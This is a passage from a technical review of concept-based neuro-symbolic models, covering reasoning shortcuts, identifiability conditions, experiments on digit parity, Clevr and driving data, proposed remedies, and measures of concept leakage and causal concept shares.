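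- An encoder that merges just one of these two pairs of digits uses three symbols and nine cells. There are 48 such encoders with 2⁷ = 128 tables each, which makes 6,144 pairs.
- An encoder that merges nothing uses every cell, so the data determine the whole table. These models have the intended semantics and don't count.

The total is 55,296, or 110,592 with the swap. For the five digits 0 to 4, the same reasoning gives 359 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 116 million if it is learned.

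The increase from 63 to 110,592 overstates the problem, because most of the joint shortcuts differ only in cells that the encoder never uses. If we count shortcuts that differ only in those cells as the same model, 120 remain (the paper's approximate counting program estimates about 127). The unused cells matter when a person overwrites a concept by hand. If a model has only ever used the symbols 0 and 1, someone who corrects a slot to "3" gets whatever value the table happens to hold there.

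### When correct answers are enough

The shortcuts disappear if the model has to give the sum instead of its parity, provided that the encoder reads each digit separately with the same function and every pair of digits occurs in the data. The sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1, …, 9 + 9 are all different, so the encoder must use a different symbol for each digit. Each cell of the rule's table then corresponds to exactly one pair of digits, and the data give the sum for that pair. In the parity task, all pairs of equal digits have the same answer, "even", so these pairs don't force the encoder to distinguish the digits.

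The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues turns the count into a guarantee. If a task has no shortcuts of the kind they count, then every model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended semantics. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The input settles the concepts. A good enough encoder could always recover the true values without ambiguity.
- The concepts settle the answer. No combination of values goes with two different labels.
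- Hedging doesn't pay. When two combinations lead to different answers, a model that splits its probability between them must end up less confident in its answer than one that commits.

The third assumption covers models that the count leaves out, which spread probability over several values, such as 50% on a 3 and 50% on a 5. Under this assumption, such a mixture cannot fit the data perfectly if one of its parts does not. The 2025 paper states the condition as "no more confident", which would allow a mixture to be as confident as a model that picks a single value. The proof requires "less confident", which is the wording in the 2026 review.

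The first two assumptions hold in many standard benchmarks, where the images are clear and the labels come from a formula. They will often fail elsewhere. A blurred photograph may not show whether a light is red, and two machines under the same thermal stress can have different outcomes. Whether the assumption about hedging holds depends on the inference layer. Layers based on probabilistic logic satisfy it. The usual weighted sum does not satisfy it for all weights, but Bortolotti and colleagues prove that it does when the weights strongly favour one answer for each combination of concepts.

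A count of zero is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Digit addition meets it because every digit affects the answer, but many practical tasks have few possible answers and many combinations of concepts. A yes-or-no decision based on ten yes-or-no concepts has 1,024 combinations and two answers, so at least 512 combinations must share an answer. Only restrictions on the encoder or extra information about the concepts could bring the count to zero in such tasks.

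The theorem also assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data. For models that come close to a perfect fit, the review by Marconato and colleagues reports a bound that Wang and colleagues proved in 2023. It holds when the rule is known, the encoder applies the same function separately to each of k parts of the input, and repeating a value k times gives a different answer for each value. The concept error rate is then at most on the order of the k-th root of the answer error rate. For the sum of two digits this is a square root, so a model that gets one sum in 10,000 wrong could still misread roughly one digit in 100.

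More recent studies examine whether the correct reading of the concepts is the only possible one. According to the review, He and Li (2025) treat each task as a set of constraints on the concept map and show that the concepts are learnable exactly when the constraints have a single solution. If there are several solutions, the error that remains after unlimited training depends on how much they disagree. Takemura and colleagues (2026) provide a procedure that checks for a single solution. They also identify a quicker test. If swapping two concept values turns one valid map into another, the task has more than one solution, but the absence of such a swap doesn't prove that the solution is unique. These results concern tasks with a known rule, because when the rule is learned, such a swap can be a harmless relabelling.

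### From correct concepts to a correct rule

Designers of concept-based models often do have concept labels, and can check the encoder against them. It is then natural to ask whether correct concepts and correct answers together guarantee a correct rule. They do under four conditions:

1. The encoder reports the correct value of every concept.
2. Every combination of concept values occurs in the data.
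3. The model's answer depends only on the reported values.
4. The model's answers on the data are correct, and the correct answer depends only on the concepts.

For any combination c, some input in the data has these values (condition 2), and the encoder outputs c for it (condition 1). The model's answer to this input is β(c), whatever else the input contains (condition 3), and that answer is β*(c) (condition 4). So β(c) = β*(c) for every combination c, which means β and β* are the same function.

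The argument also works if the encoder relabels the concepts by some one-to-one function r. It then gives β(r(c)) = β*(c), so the inference layer undoes the relabelling and then applies the true rule. Such a model has the intended semantics if r relabels each concept separately.

Knowing the function is enough to determine which concept values lead to which answer, including whether more stress ever lowers the predicted risk of failure, but not how the layer computes that answer. For example, one layer could add two digits and check whether the sum is odd, another could check whether each digit is odd and see whether the results differ, and a third could look the answer up in a table. All three give the same answer for every input. Researchers who search ordinary networks for a human algorithm face the same ambiguity. If stress causes failure through degradation in the engineer's account,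 and the model reports stress but not degradation, no number of correct answers can show that the layer computes degradation on the way. The four conditions also don't constrain links between the concepts. The model of heated metal could meet all four, even though its colour variable did not respond when someone changed its temperature variable.

**Without correct concepts**, the argument fails at the step that relies on the encoder outputting c. An encoder that reduces digits to their parity can be paired with a rule that is right for 0 and 1 but nonsense for every other symbol. An encoder can also compute the answer, so that the inference layer only copies it, as in the fourth alarm model.

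**Without full coverage**, the data don't determine the answers for the missing combinations. If m combinations are missing and there are q possible answers, q^m different rules fit the data equally well. The second alarm model had the right concepts but the wrong rule because low pressure with an open valve never occurred in training. Full coverage is rare even in artificial data. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' tasks, each image shows two to four simple objects, and each object has one of 96 combinations of shape, colour, material and size. That allows about 86 million combinations per image, but the training set has only 6,000 images.

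Restricting the form of the rule can make up for missing data. If the true rule and the learned rule are both weighted sums of k concepts plus a constant, and the answer is a number, k + 1 well-chosen combinations of concept values are enough to determine all the weights and the constant. This only helps if the true rule is a weighted sum.

**If the answer depends on something besides the concepts**, the inference layer may contribute little or nothing. When a side channel decides the alarm, the answers and concepts can all be correct whatever rule the inference layer holds. Leakage causes a milder version of this problem. The derivation treats the reported values as definite, but many models pass on probabilities, and the inference layer can respond to other information those probabilities encode.

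**If the answers are very accurate but not perfect**, the rule can be entirely wrong for a rare combination of concepts. A model with 99.5% accuracy might fail on every case of a combination that makes up 0.5% of the data, and those cases might be the dangerous ones. Accuracy guarantees even less about the rule when the concepts don't fully determine the answer. If machines at a certain stress level fail 60% of the time, a model gets the best possible accuracy by predicting failure for all of them, whether it estimates the risk at 60% or 95%. For the model to learn the correct probability, training has to reward accurate probabilities, as maximum likelihood does.

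### What concept labels and a supplied rule leave open

Correlated concepts are a common reason for incomplete coverage. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that when two concepts are strongly correlated, the inference layer can use either one, even if the encoder predicted both correctly throughout training. Suppose that in the operator's records the valve is closed whenever the pressure is low and open whenever it is normal. Two of the four states never occur, so four rules fit the records: raise the alarm if the pressure is low, if the valve is closed, if both are true, or if at least one is true. Labelling the pressure and the valve in every record would not help to choose between the rules. If the correlation is strong but not perfect, a few exceptions distinguish the rules, but a model can get those exceptions wrong and lose little accuracy.

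Concept labels do not always guarantee a correct encoder either. Marconato and colleagues warn in their review that a flexible encoder may match the labels on every labelled combination and still misread the others, so in the worst case it needs labels for all combinations. An encoder that reads each object separately needs fewer labels, because once it has learned to recognise a 3 in one pair of digits, it can recognise a 3 in any other pair.

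Supplying the correct rule fixes β but does not guarantee correct concepts. All 63 shortcuts in the four-digit parity task already assume the correct rule. Training the inference layer on true concept values and their answers until it matches β* exactly doesn't guarantee correct concepts either, because this training never involves the encoder. A supplied rule determines the concepts by itself only if every combination of concept values has a different answer. For two yes-or-no concepts, the rule 2·C_1 + C_2 does this, with answers from 0 to 3. The rule "C_1 or C_2" gives the same answer for three of the four combinations, so the encoder can confuse those three without changing the answer.

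A second task that uses the same concepts can rule out some wrong readings of them, depending on the task. Marconato and colleagues consider a model that has seen only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and get both right. Also asking whether the first digit is larger than the second rules out this reading, but reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 passes both tests. They recommend asking for the product instead and state that only the correct reading then passes, but a model that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets both sums and both products right. More varied examples of the original task work better here. If the data also include 5 + 5 = 10, the model has to read 5 correctly, and therefore also 4, because 4 + 5 = 9. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 means it has to read 3 correctly too, and therefore 2, because 3 + 2 = 5.

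## Controlled experiments where the right concepts and rule are known

Counting shortcuts shows which faulty models could fit the data, but not which ones training produces. To find out, researchers first choose the concepts and the rule, then generate images that show those concepts and answers that follow from the rule. Because they know the correct concepts and rule, they can score a trained model's answers, concepts and rule separately.

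Bortolotti and colleagues ran controlled experiments on three tasks. In two of them, the model sees a pair of handwritten digits. It predicts their sum in one task and whether the sum is odd in the other. The third task uses a version of Clevr, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The model has to sort the scenes into three classes by rules such as "contains a large cube and a large cylinder".

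### Scoring the concepts and the rule separately

In a model trained without concept labels, symbol 7 might stand for the digit 2. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore run the encoder on the test images and measure how strongly each symbol correlates with each true digit. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The concept score compares the model's symbols with the true digits under this pairing.

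To score the rule, they bypass the encoder. They translate a pair of true digits into the model's symbols, enter these into the inference layer and check the answer. For example, if 2 corresponds to the symbol 7 and 3 to the symbol 0, they test the pair (2, 3) by entering 7 and 0. They test all 100 pairs in the digit tasks and a random sample of 100 combinations in Clevr.

The table gives F1 scores averaged over five training runs. F1 runs from 0 to 1. For each class, it combines the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.

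| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Sum: rule | Parity: answers | Parity: concepts | Parity: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the rule supplied | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model without concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a truth table | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
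| Learned truth table with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| The same with several encoders | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Self-explainable neural network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

All of these models read each digit separately, so the addition task has no shortcuts. Most recovered both the digits and the rule from the sums alone. The self-explainable network did worse, but it doesn't meet the assumptions of the identifiability theorem. The model with several encoders is somewhat less accurate, but its confidence is better calibrated.

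Even in this task, small changes in training kept the model from learning the rule correctly. Without the training term that encourages it to use all its symbols, the concept bottleneck model still scored 0.98 on answers, but only 0.74 on concepts and 0.37 on the rule. Another variant, which kept the term and also received labels for two of the ten digits, scored 0.98 on answers and 0.99 on concepts, but 0.67 on the rule.

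This last result probably occurs because the encoder passes probabilities to the inference layer. If it passed definite digits, correct digits and correct sums for every pair would determine the rule. The encoder may rate 3 as the most probable digit, which the concept score counts as correct, and still give the other digits some weight. The inference layer then learns to work with these mixtures, but the rule test gives it definite digits. Consistent with this, the variant's answers were much less confident than those of the model that recovered the rule. The rule score is more relevant to someone who plans to overwrite a concept by hand, because they would usually enter a definite value.

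### What the models learned instead of digits

In the parity task, concept scores stayed below 0.5 for every model, including DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule from the start. The task's training set contained every pair of digits, so missing combinations did not cause the failures.

The two models with learned truth tables and a single encoder scored 0.07 on concepts, almost certainly because they had learned only to tell odd digits from even ones. Suppose an encoder uses one symbol for all even digits and another for all odd digits. The matching can pair each symbol with only one digit, so the encoder gets two digits in ten right, for an accuracy of about 20%. Each symbol has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1 for its paired digit, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 1/3. The other eight digits score zero, so the average F1 is (2 × 1/3) / 10 ≈ 0.07. The measured accuracies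 were 20% and 22%, and a separate measure of merging shows that these models used only two of their ten symbols.

Their rule scores are about 0.5 because, with two symbols in use, training determines only four of the 100 cells in the rule's table, and the other 96 are right about half the time by chance. The low score therefore shows that the rule would fail if the layer received real digits, not that the model applies a bad rule to its own symbols.

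The self-explainable network used all ten symbols, so it had not simply reduced the digits to odd and even, but its concept score was only 0.49.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested three models on Clevr. All three scored 0.99 on answers and no more than 0.25 on concepts. The two that had to learn the rule scored 0.01 on it. Most of the 100 combinations in that rule test had probably never occurred in training, so the score shows that the learned rules did not generalise. It does not measure how well they worked on familiar scenes.

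### Supplying concepts, the rule or both

Bortolotti and colleagues also varied concept supervision and rule supervision separately. They trained a concept bottleneck model on the parity task but left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. Concept supervision gave the encoder the true digits, and rule supervision gave the inference layer the true digits together with the correct answers. The table shows F1 scores with standard deviations over five runs.

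| Concept labels | Rule supervision | Answers, seen pairs | Rule, seen pairs | Answers, unseen pairs | Rule, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.47 ± 0.07 |
| none | full | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.58 ± 0.08 |
| full | none | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| full | full | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.27 |

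The answers on the seen pairs look equally good in all four rows. The correct answer on the unseen pairs is always "odd", so random guessing would score about 0.5. A score of 0.01 means the model answered "even" almost every time, with no sign in its earlier results that it would.

Concept labels alone raised the score on unseen pairs only to 0.40, since they leave the rule for the missing pairs open.

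The row with only rule supervision is harder to interpret. If the inference layer had applied the true rule, the model could have answered the seen pairs correctly only if the encoder preserved or reversed the parity of every digit. The model would then have answered the unseen pairs correctly too, but it did not, so the layer can't have been applying the true rule to the inputs it received. Perhaps the encoder sent it mixtures of several digits, which the rule supervision did not cover. Either way, this row is weak evidence about models that have a correct rule and wrong concepts.

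Answers on the unseen pairs were reliable only with both kinds of supervision. The rule score of 0.69 was still well below the answer score of 0.97, which may again reflect the difference between probabilities and definite digits. The rule score also varied widely across the five runs, with a spread of 0.27, so some runs probably learned a nearly perfect rule.

These experiments show that the failures happen in ordinary training and may not appear at all in scores on familiar data. They can't show how common the failures are elsewhere, because the digits are easy to recognise, the rule has no exceptions, and the researchers deliberately removed a quarter of all pairs. The researchers also took the correct concepts from the dataset's labels and didn't ask people which concepts they use.

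### Pedestrians and red lights

Driving data are closer to a real use. BDD-OIA, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, contains dashcam images labeled for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a green light or an obstacle. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained DeepProbLog on these images with the traffic rules built in. One rule is to stop for either a pedestrian or a red light, so a model can confuse the two and still stop correctly.

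| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and action labels | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| The same, with a term that spreads predictions over the concepts | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| The same, with concept labels | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The same, with both | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The concept score is an average over all 21 concepts, so it doesn't measure how often the model mistook a pedestrian for a red light, the confusion Marconato and colleagues use to illustrate the problem. The error they observed was in one way cruder, because for some actions the model reported the same set of concepts regardless of what the training images contained.

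Concept labels helped a lot but lowered action scores by about three points. Part of the problem is that many images in which a left turn is safe are labeled as lacking the necessary concepts. For left turns, the concepts stayed merged even with supervision. A low concept score on real images can therefore reflect bad annotation as well as a bad encoder.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the driving task, to test what happens when the rule changes. They trained models under the normal rules, then tested them with an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's action score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and the score for Logic Tensor Networks, which encode rules in fuzzy logic, fell from 0.82 to 0.72.

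Their average concept scores under the normal rules were 0.49 and 0.46, so the model with the slightly lower score lost less. An average over 21 concepts is probably too coarse to predict this kind of failure, because only some confusions matter under the ambulance's rules.

### Remedies when the rule is known

Most tests of remedies supply the correct rule and try to repair the concepts. The simplest remedy is to make the encoder read each object separately. Marconato and colleagues (2023) trained 30 near-perfect models with each of three methods on digit addition, using every pair of digits. Between 83% and 100% of the models learned a shortcut when the encoder read both digits at once, and none did when it read them one at a time.

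Reading the digits separately is not enough when the data have gaps. In a harder version of the task, the training set has only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get all the sums right. The table gives the concept scores for this version. "Reconstruction" means that the model must also redraw the image from its concepts and a description of the handwriting. "Spreading" rewards the model for using all its symbols. The concept labels cover only the digits 4 and 9.

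| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reconstruction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Spreading | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Concept labels | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Spreading and concept labels | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

No single remedy worked, and the best combination depended on the method. The semantic loss, which penalises predictions that break the rule, benefited least. Marconato and colleagues suggest this is because it predicts the answers with a separate neural layer, which leaves it more freedom. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) likewise find that how a system connects its rules to its neural network is critical for avoiding shortcuts.

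Training on a second task can help even more. With a training set of three digit pairs, models that learned only the sums had concept scores of zero, while those that learned both sums and products scored between 0.98 and 1.00. This approach requires a suitable second task, which a driving dataset may not have.

**Labelled examples as anchors.** Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use very few concept labels but involve them in every prediction. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers z. For each concept c, it averages the lists for the labelled examples to get a prototype m_c. The probability of the concept then depends on the distance to its prototype:

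p(c | image) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − m_c′‖²).

An image that looks like the labelled 4 is therefore likely to be classified as a 4, even if another digit would also fit the sum. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's concept score on the task with 16 pairs rose from 0.04 to 0.96. Pretraining the encoder on the same images, with over 150 altered copies, raised the score only to 0.55.

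The method helped much less with real driving. With 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA, the concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. (The starting point is far below the 0.39 from the 2023 study, so the two studies probably scored the concepts differently.) The model did merge fewer concepts. A single example can't capture all the ways an obstacle can appear on a road, whereas handwritten 4s look much alike. The method also needs an example of nearly every concept. In a task with coloured shapes, leaving one concept without a label cut the score from 0.94 to 0.65.

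Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, keep the prototypes but change how the rule enters training. They list concept combinations that would give the correct answer, weight each one by how well it fits the prototypes, and train the encoder towards the weighted average. Concept accuracy on the even and odd digits task was 96%, compared with 85% in a rerun of the earlier prototype method. However, Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for the same combination of prototypes and semantic loss, which makes the gain less clear. Results in the rerun varied widely between training runs, so the newer method may mainly be more stable. The two methods were about equal on a Sudoku task and one with coloured shapes. Galván-López and colleagues leave real driving images to future work.

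In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) accept that a model may be unable to find the right concepts, and try to make it less confident about the doubtful ones. They train several encoders that all give correct answers but differ as much as possible in the concepts they predict, then average those predictions. If one encoder predicts a pedestrian and another a red light, the average is split between the two.

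On BDD-OIA, this reduced the gap between the model's confidence in its concepts and their accuracy from 0.84 to 0.58. That made it easier to see which concepts to distrust, though it did not correct them. The uncertainty also shows where labels would be most useful. In a task with coloured shapes, 50 label requests based on this uncertainty raised concept accuracy above 90%, whereas accuracy levelled off at around 75% when requests were based on an ordinary model's confidence.

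### Remedies when the model must also learn the rule

Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) tested the usual remedies on the parity task with a learned rule. Concept labels improved both the concepts and the rule. Reconstruction, spreading and contrastive learning improved neither, even in combination. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to treat altered copies of an image alike, did keep the models from merging digits, but a model can use ten separate symbols and still assign them to the wrong digits. Supervising the rule did not help either.

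The newer prototype methods don't address this problem, because they assume someone has supplied the correct rule. In their 2026 review, Marconato and colleagues still list finding effective remedies that don't require heavy annotation as an open problem.

*Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports experiments that trained vision-language models on the synthetic driving task directly from images and actions. These larger models already recognise pedestrians and traffic lights from their broad prior training. Training on the driving task helped them recognise concepts in images unlike those they had trained on, but they struggled to learn the traffic rules.

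## Measurements of whether concept-based models rely on the concepts they report

The controlled experiments scored a model's concepts by comparing them with the true ones. A model can score well and still base its answers on something else, because the concept variables can carry extra information or the model can bypass them altogether.

### Leakage

Marconato and colleagues, in the paper where they based alignment on name transfer, illustrate leakage (information in a concept variable beyond its own concept) with dSprites, a dataset of images that each show a white shape on a black background. Suppose we train an encoder to report the shape and its size, with labels for both, on images where the shape is always in the centre. We then freeze the encoder, move the shapes towards the top-right or bottom-left corner, and train a classifier to tell which corner is closer from the shape and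 size variables alone. Shape and size are unrelated to position, so the classifier should do no better than chance. In practice it does better, even when the encoder is trained with full concept labels, so the variables must also contain information about position.

Marconato and colleagues define the amount of leakage as the advantage that the concept variables give:

Λ = max E[log q(Y | M)] − max E[log r(Y)].

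M stands for the shape and size variables, Y for the correct corner, q for a classifier that receives M, and r for one that receives no input. If both corners are equally common, r scores at best log(1/2) ≈ −0.69. If q is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident, it scores about −0.50. The leakage is the difference between the two scores, 0.19.

Their Proposition 3 states that Λ is zero if the variables contain no information about position. The experimenter chooses the position independently of shape and size. If M depends only on shape, size and unrelated noise, it is independent of position and therefore of the correct corner, so the classifier can learn only how common each corner is. Variables that satisfy D1 (each responds to its own concept and no other) meet this condition. Leakage above zero therefore proves that variable-level alignment has failed.

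Zero leakage on one task does not prove that the shape variable M contains no information about position. The preprint infers this from the inequality I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G), where I measures shared information, Y is the correct corner and G is the position. But Y depends only on G, and processing a signal cannot add information to it, so the inequality should be I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G). Suppose, for example, that the shape variable reveals which side of the diagonal from bottom left to top right the shape is on. If shapes near each corner fall equally often on both sides, knowing the side does not help tell the corners apart, so Λ is zero even though the variable reveals something about position.

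### Why concept accuracy misses leakage

Concept accuracy usually depends only on whether a score falls on the right side of a cutoff, so the overheating score that varied with humidity would count as fully accurate. However, the inference layer receives the exact score and can recover the humidity from it. If humidity helps predict failure and is not among the concepts, a model trained on concepts and answers together can improve its answers by passing humidity information through the score, without lowering its concept accuracy.

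*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". This kind of leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly harm performance. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies concept layers added to already trained networks and finds that correct answers don't imply that the layer has extracted the intended concepts.

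*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes designs that try to prevent leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no before the inference layer receives it. The rounded values contain only the concepts if they are always correct, but any errors can still carry information. The third alarm model's slots were strictly 0 or 1, yet its pressure slot still depended on the valve. This supports Marconato and colleagues, who trace leakage to the encoder's failure to keep other factors out, over Havasi and colleagues, who traced it to the use of continuous variables for yes-or-no concepts.

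### Scores for leaked information

Several measures compare what a predicted concept reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals. With Ĉ_i for the predicted concept and C_i for the true one, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns the difference into a score. It adds a second score for how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the two true concepts do.

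However, a difference can miss leakage. Suppose failure depends equally on heat and humidity, and a variable called "overheating" stores humidity instead of heat. This variable provides as much information about failure as true overheating would, so the difference is zero. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) avoids this by using I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information the predicted concepts add about the answer when the true concepts are already known.

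Other tests don't require estimating information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. It then trains one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values of the same concepts. Concepts that are irrelevant to the answer should be useless to both classifiers, so if the one trained on predicted values does much better, that indicates leakage. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines the encoder of one trained model with the inference layer of another. If both models use the concepts in their ordinary sense, the parts should be interchangeable, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that each model's encoder and inference layer learned their own meanings for the concepts.

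A low leakage score is desirable only if the model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures, with one training run each. On task leakage, a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, a concept embedding model (which represents each concept by a vector) scored 0.098, and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concepts contain almost no extra information, but they do little to explain its answers.

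Removal tests check whether a model's answer depends on its concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks concepts by their contribution to a prediction, then either deletes the top few or keeps only those. On two image collections, the top concepts held substantially more of the information behind the decision than randomly chosen ones. The ranking therefore identifies concepts that the inference layer uses, but a concept containing a lot of leaked information would also rank highly.

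### Swapping concepts between similar inputs

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the effect on a model's output passes through each concept. The main task is a flight simulation in which a trained controller sets the pitch and roll of an aircraft following another. The concepts, taken from pilots' vocabulary, are lead pursuit (the nose points ahead of the other aircraft), lag pursuit (the nose points behind it), climb and dive. Exactly one pursuit concept and exactly one of climb and dive are active at any time.

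They compared two ways of adding concepts to the same controller. The earlier one, CW-Net, represents each concept by a single number. Kenny and colleagues have also used it in a real car. The new one, CCW-Net, represents each concept by a vector, with 16 numbers in the flight task. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how it is present. An absent concept should have a vector of length zero, which adds nothing of its own to the output. CCW-Net also has extra training terms, one of which penalises any effect of absent concepts on the output.

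The measurement works by swapping concept values between similar situations. To compare climbing with diving during lead pursuit, for example, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They collect test inputs with the labels "lead pursuit, climb" and others with the labels "lead pursuit, dive".
2. For a given test input, they draw similar inputs from both groups.
3. They compute the concept values for these inputs and build hybrids that take some values from the climbing case and some from the diving case. The values for climb and dive always move together, so that no hybrid climbs and dives at once.
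4. They feed the hybrids to the output layer and record how the output changes when one concept's value switches from the climbing case to the diving case. They average this over many inputs and over every order in which the values could switch.

Each concept's share is the size of its average effect divided by the total for all concepts:

share_j = ‖effect_j‖ / Σ_k ‖effect_k‖.

In the flight task, a concept's effect comes only from comparisons in which its own label stays the same. Swapping climb and dive gives the effects of lead and lag pursuit, and swapping lead and lag gives the effects of climb and dive.

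The table shows the total share of the active concepts, averaged over ten training runs. The driving task uses a simulated car on a track, with the concepts straight, left and right. The bird task uses CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 species with 112 visual attributes. The last column gives the share that active concepts would have if every concept had the same effect.

| Task | Model | Concept accuracy | Share of active concepts | Even spread |
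|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | CW-Net | 91.2% (pursuit), 98.2% (climb or dive) | 50.0 ± 6.2% | 50% |
| Flight | CCW-Net | 95.7% (pursuit), 99.3% (climb or dive) | 94.5 ± 2.2% | 50% |
| Driving | CW-Net | 90.0% | 33.1 ± 1.6% | 33% |
| Driving | CCW-Net | 92.6% | 89.8 ± 2.5% | 33% |
| Birds | Standard concept bottleneck | 97.7% | 41.6 ± 0.6% | about 6% |
| Birds | CCW-Net | 99.6% | 91.3 ± 0.3% | about 6% |

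CW-Net predicted its concepts accurately, but the active concepts had no more influence than the absent ones. For example, during lead pursuit with a climb, the largest share of influence (41%) went through "lag pursuit". Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture. Without the extra training terms, CCW-Net still scored 88.1% in the flight task and 87.5% in the driving task, while adding those terms to CW-Net raised its flight score to only 51.7%.

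**Label noise.** Corrupting 10% of the concept labels lowered CCW-Net's active share in the flight task from 97.3% to 71.6%. (These tests used a larger encoder, so the starting share differs from the one in the table.) Accuracy on the pursuit concepts fell only from 96.4% to 96.2%. In the driving task, the share fell from 75.3% to 61.8% and accuracy from 93.4% to 92.3%. An encoder trained on noisy labels probably learns to give absent concepts a small positive value. The value stays below the cutoff, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, but the vector no longer has length zero and can influence the output. Missing labels lowered the share far less than wrong ones. With labels on only 10% of the data, the flight share was still 93.3%.

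The most extreme result came from adding a placebo concept to a version of CCW-Net without the extra training terms. The placebo carried 98.2% of the effect and the active concepts 0.9%, although the model still predicted the real concepts with 95.7% and 99.4% accuracy. The network probably used the placebo's own 16 numbers to store whatever the output required. With the extra terms, the placebo's share fell to 28.2%, which is still large.

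**Disentanglement.** In Rountree and colleagues' tests, some models scored high for disentanglement even though their active concepts didn't carry most of the effect. CW-Net scored 0.998 for disentanglement in the flight task and predicted its concepts well, but its active concepts carried only 50% of the effect. For iVAE, a method for learning variables that each track a separate factor, the share was 47.6%, despite scores of 1.000 for disentanglement, 0.891 for completeness and 1.000 for informativeness. The iVAE result is weaker evidence because the method's concept accuracy was close to chance, at 52.5% and 49.1%. If variables don't track the concepts they are named after, there is no reason to expect the active concepts to carry most of the effect.

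### What the shares measure

Because of the rule about unchanged labels, the flight figures describe how information beyond the labels passes through the concepts. If the value for lead pursuit meant only yes or no, it would be the same in the climbing case and the diving case, because both aircraft are in lead pursuit, and swapping it would change nothing. If all four concepts were like this, there would be no effect to divide into shares. In CCW-Net this extra information passes mostly through concepts that are present, and in CW-Net equally through present and absent ones. The figures don't measure how strongly the controls respond when the aircraft goes from lead to lag pursuit. They also don't show how large the effects are, since the shares add up to 100% whatever the size of the total effect.

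The driving results are more relevant. There are only three concepts, and every swap changes the active one, so no comparison keeps its label the same. Rountree and colleagues instead credit it with the whole effect of the two concepts that change. Although this method favors the active concept, its share in CW-Net was only 33%. When the car went from driving straight to turning left, the value for "right", which should have stayed at "no", moved the output about as much as the values for "straight" and "left" combined.

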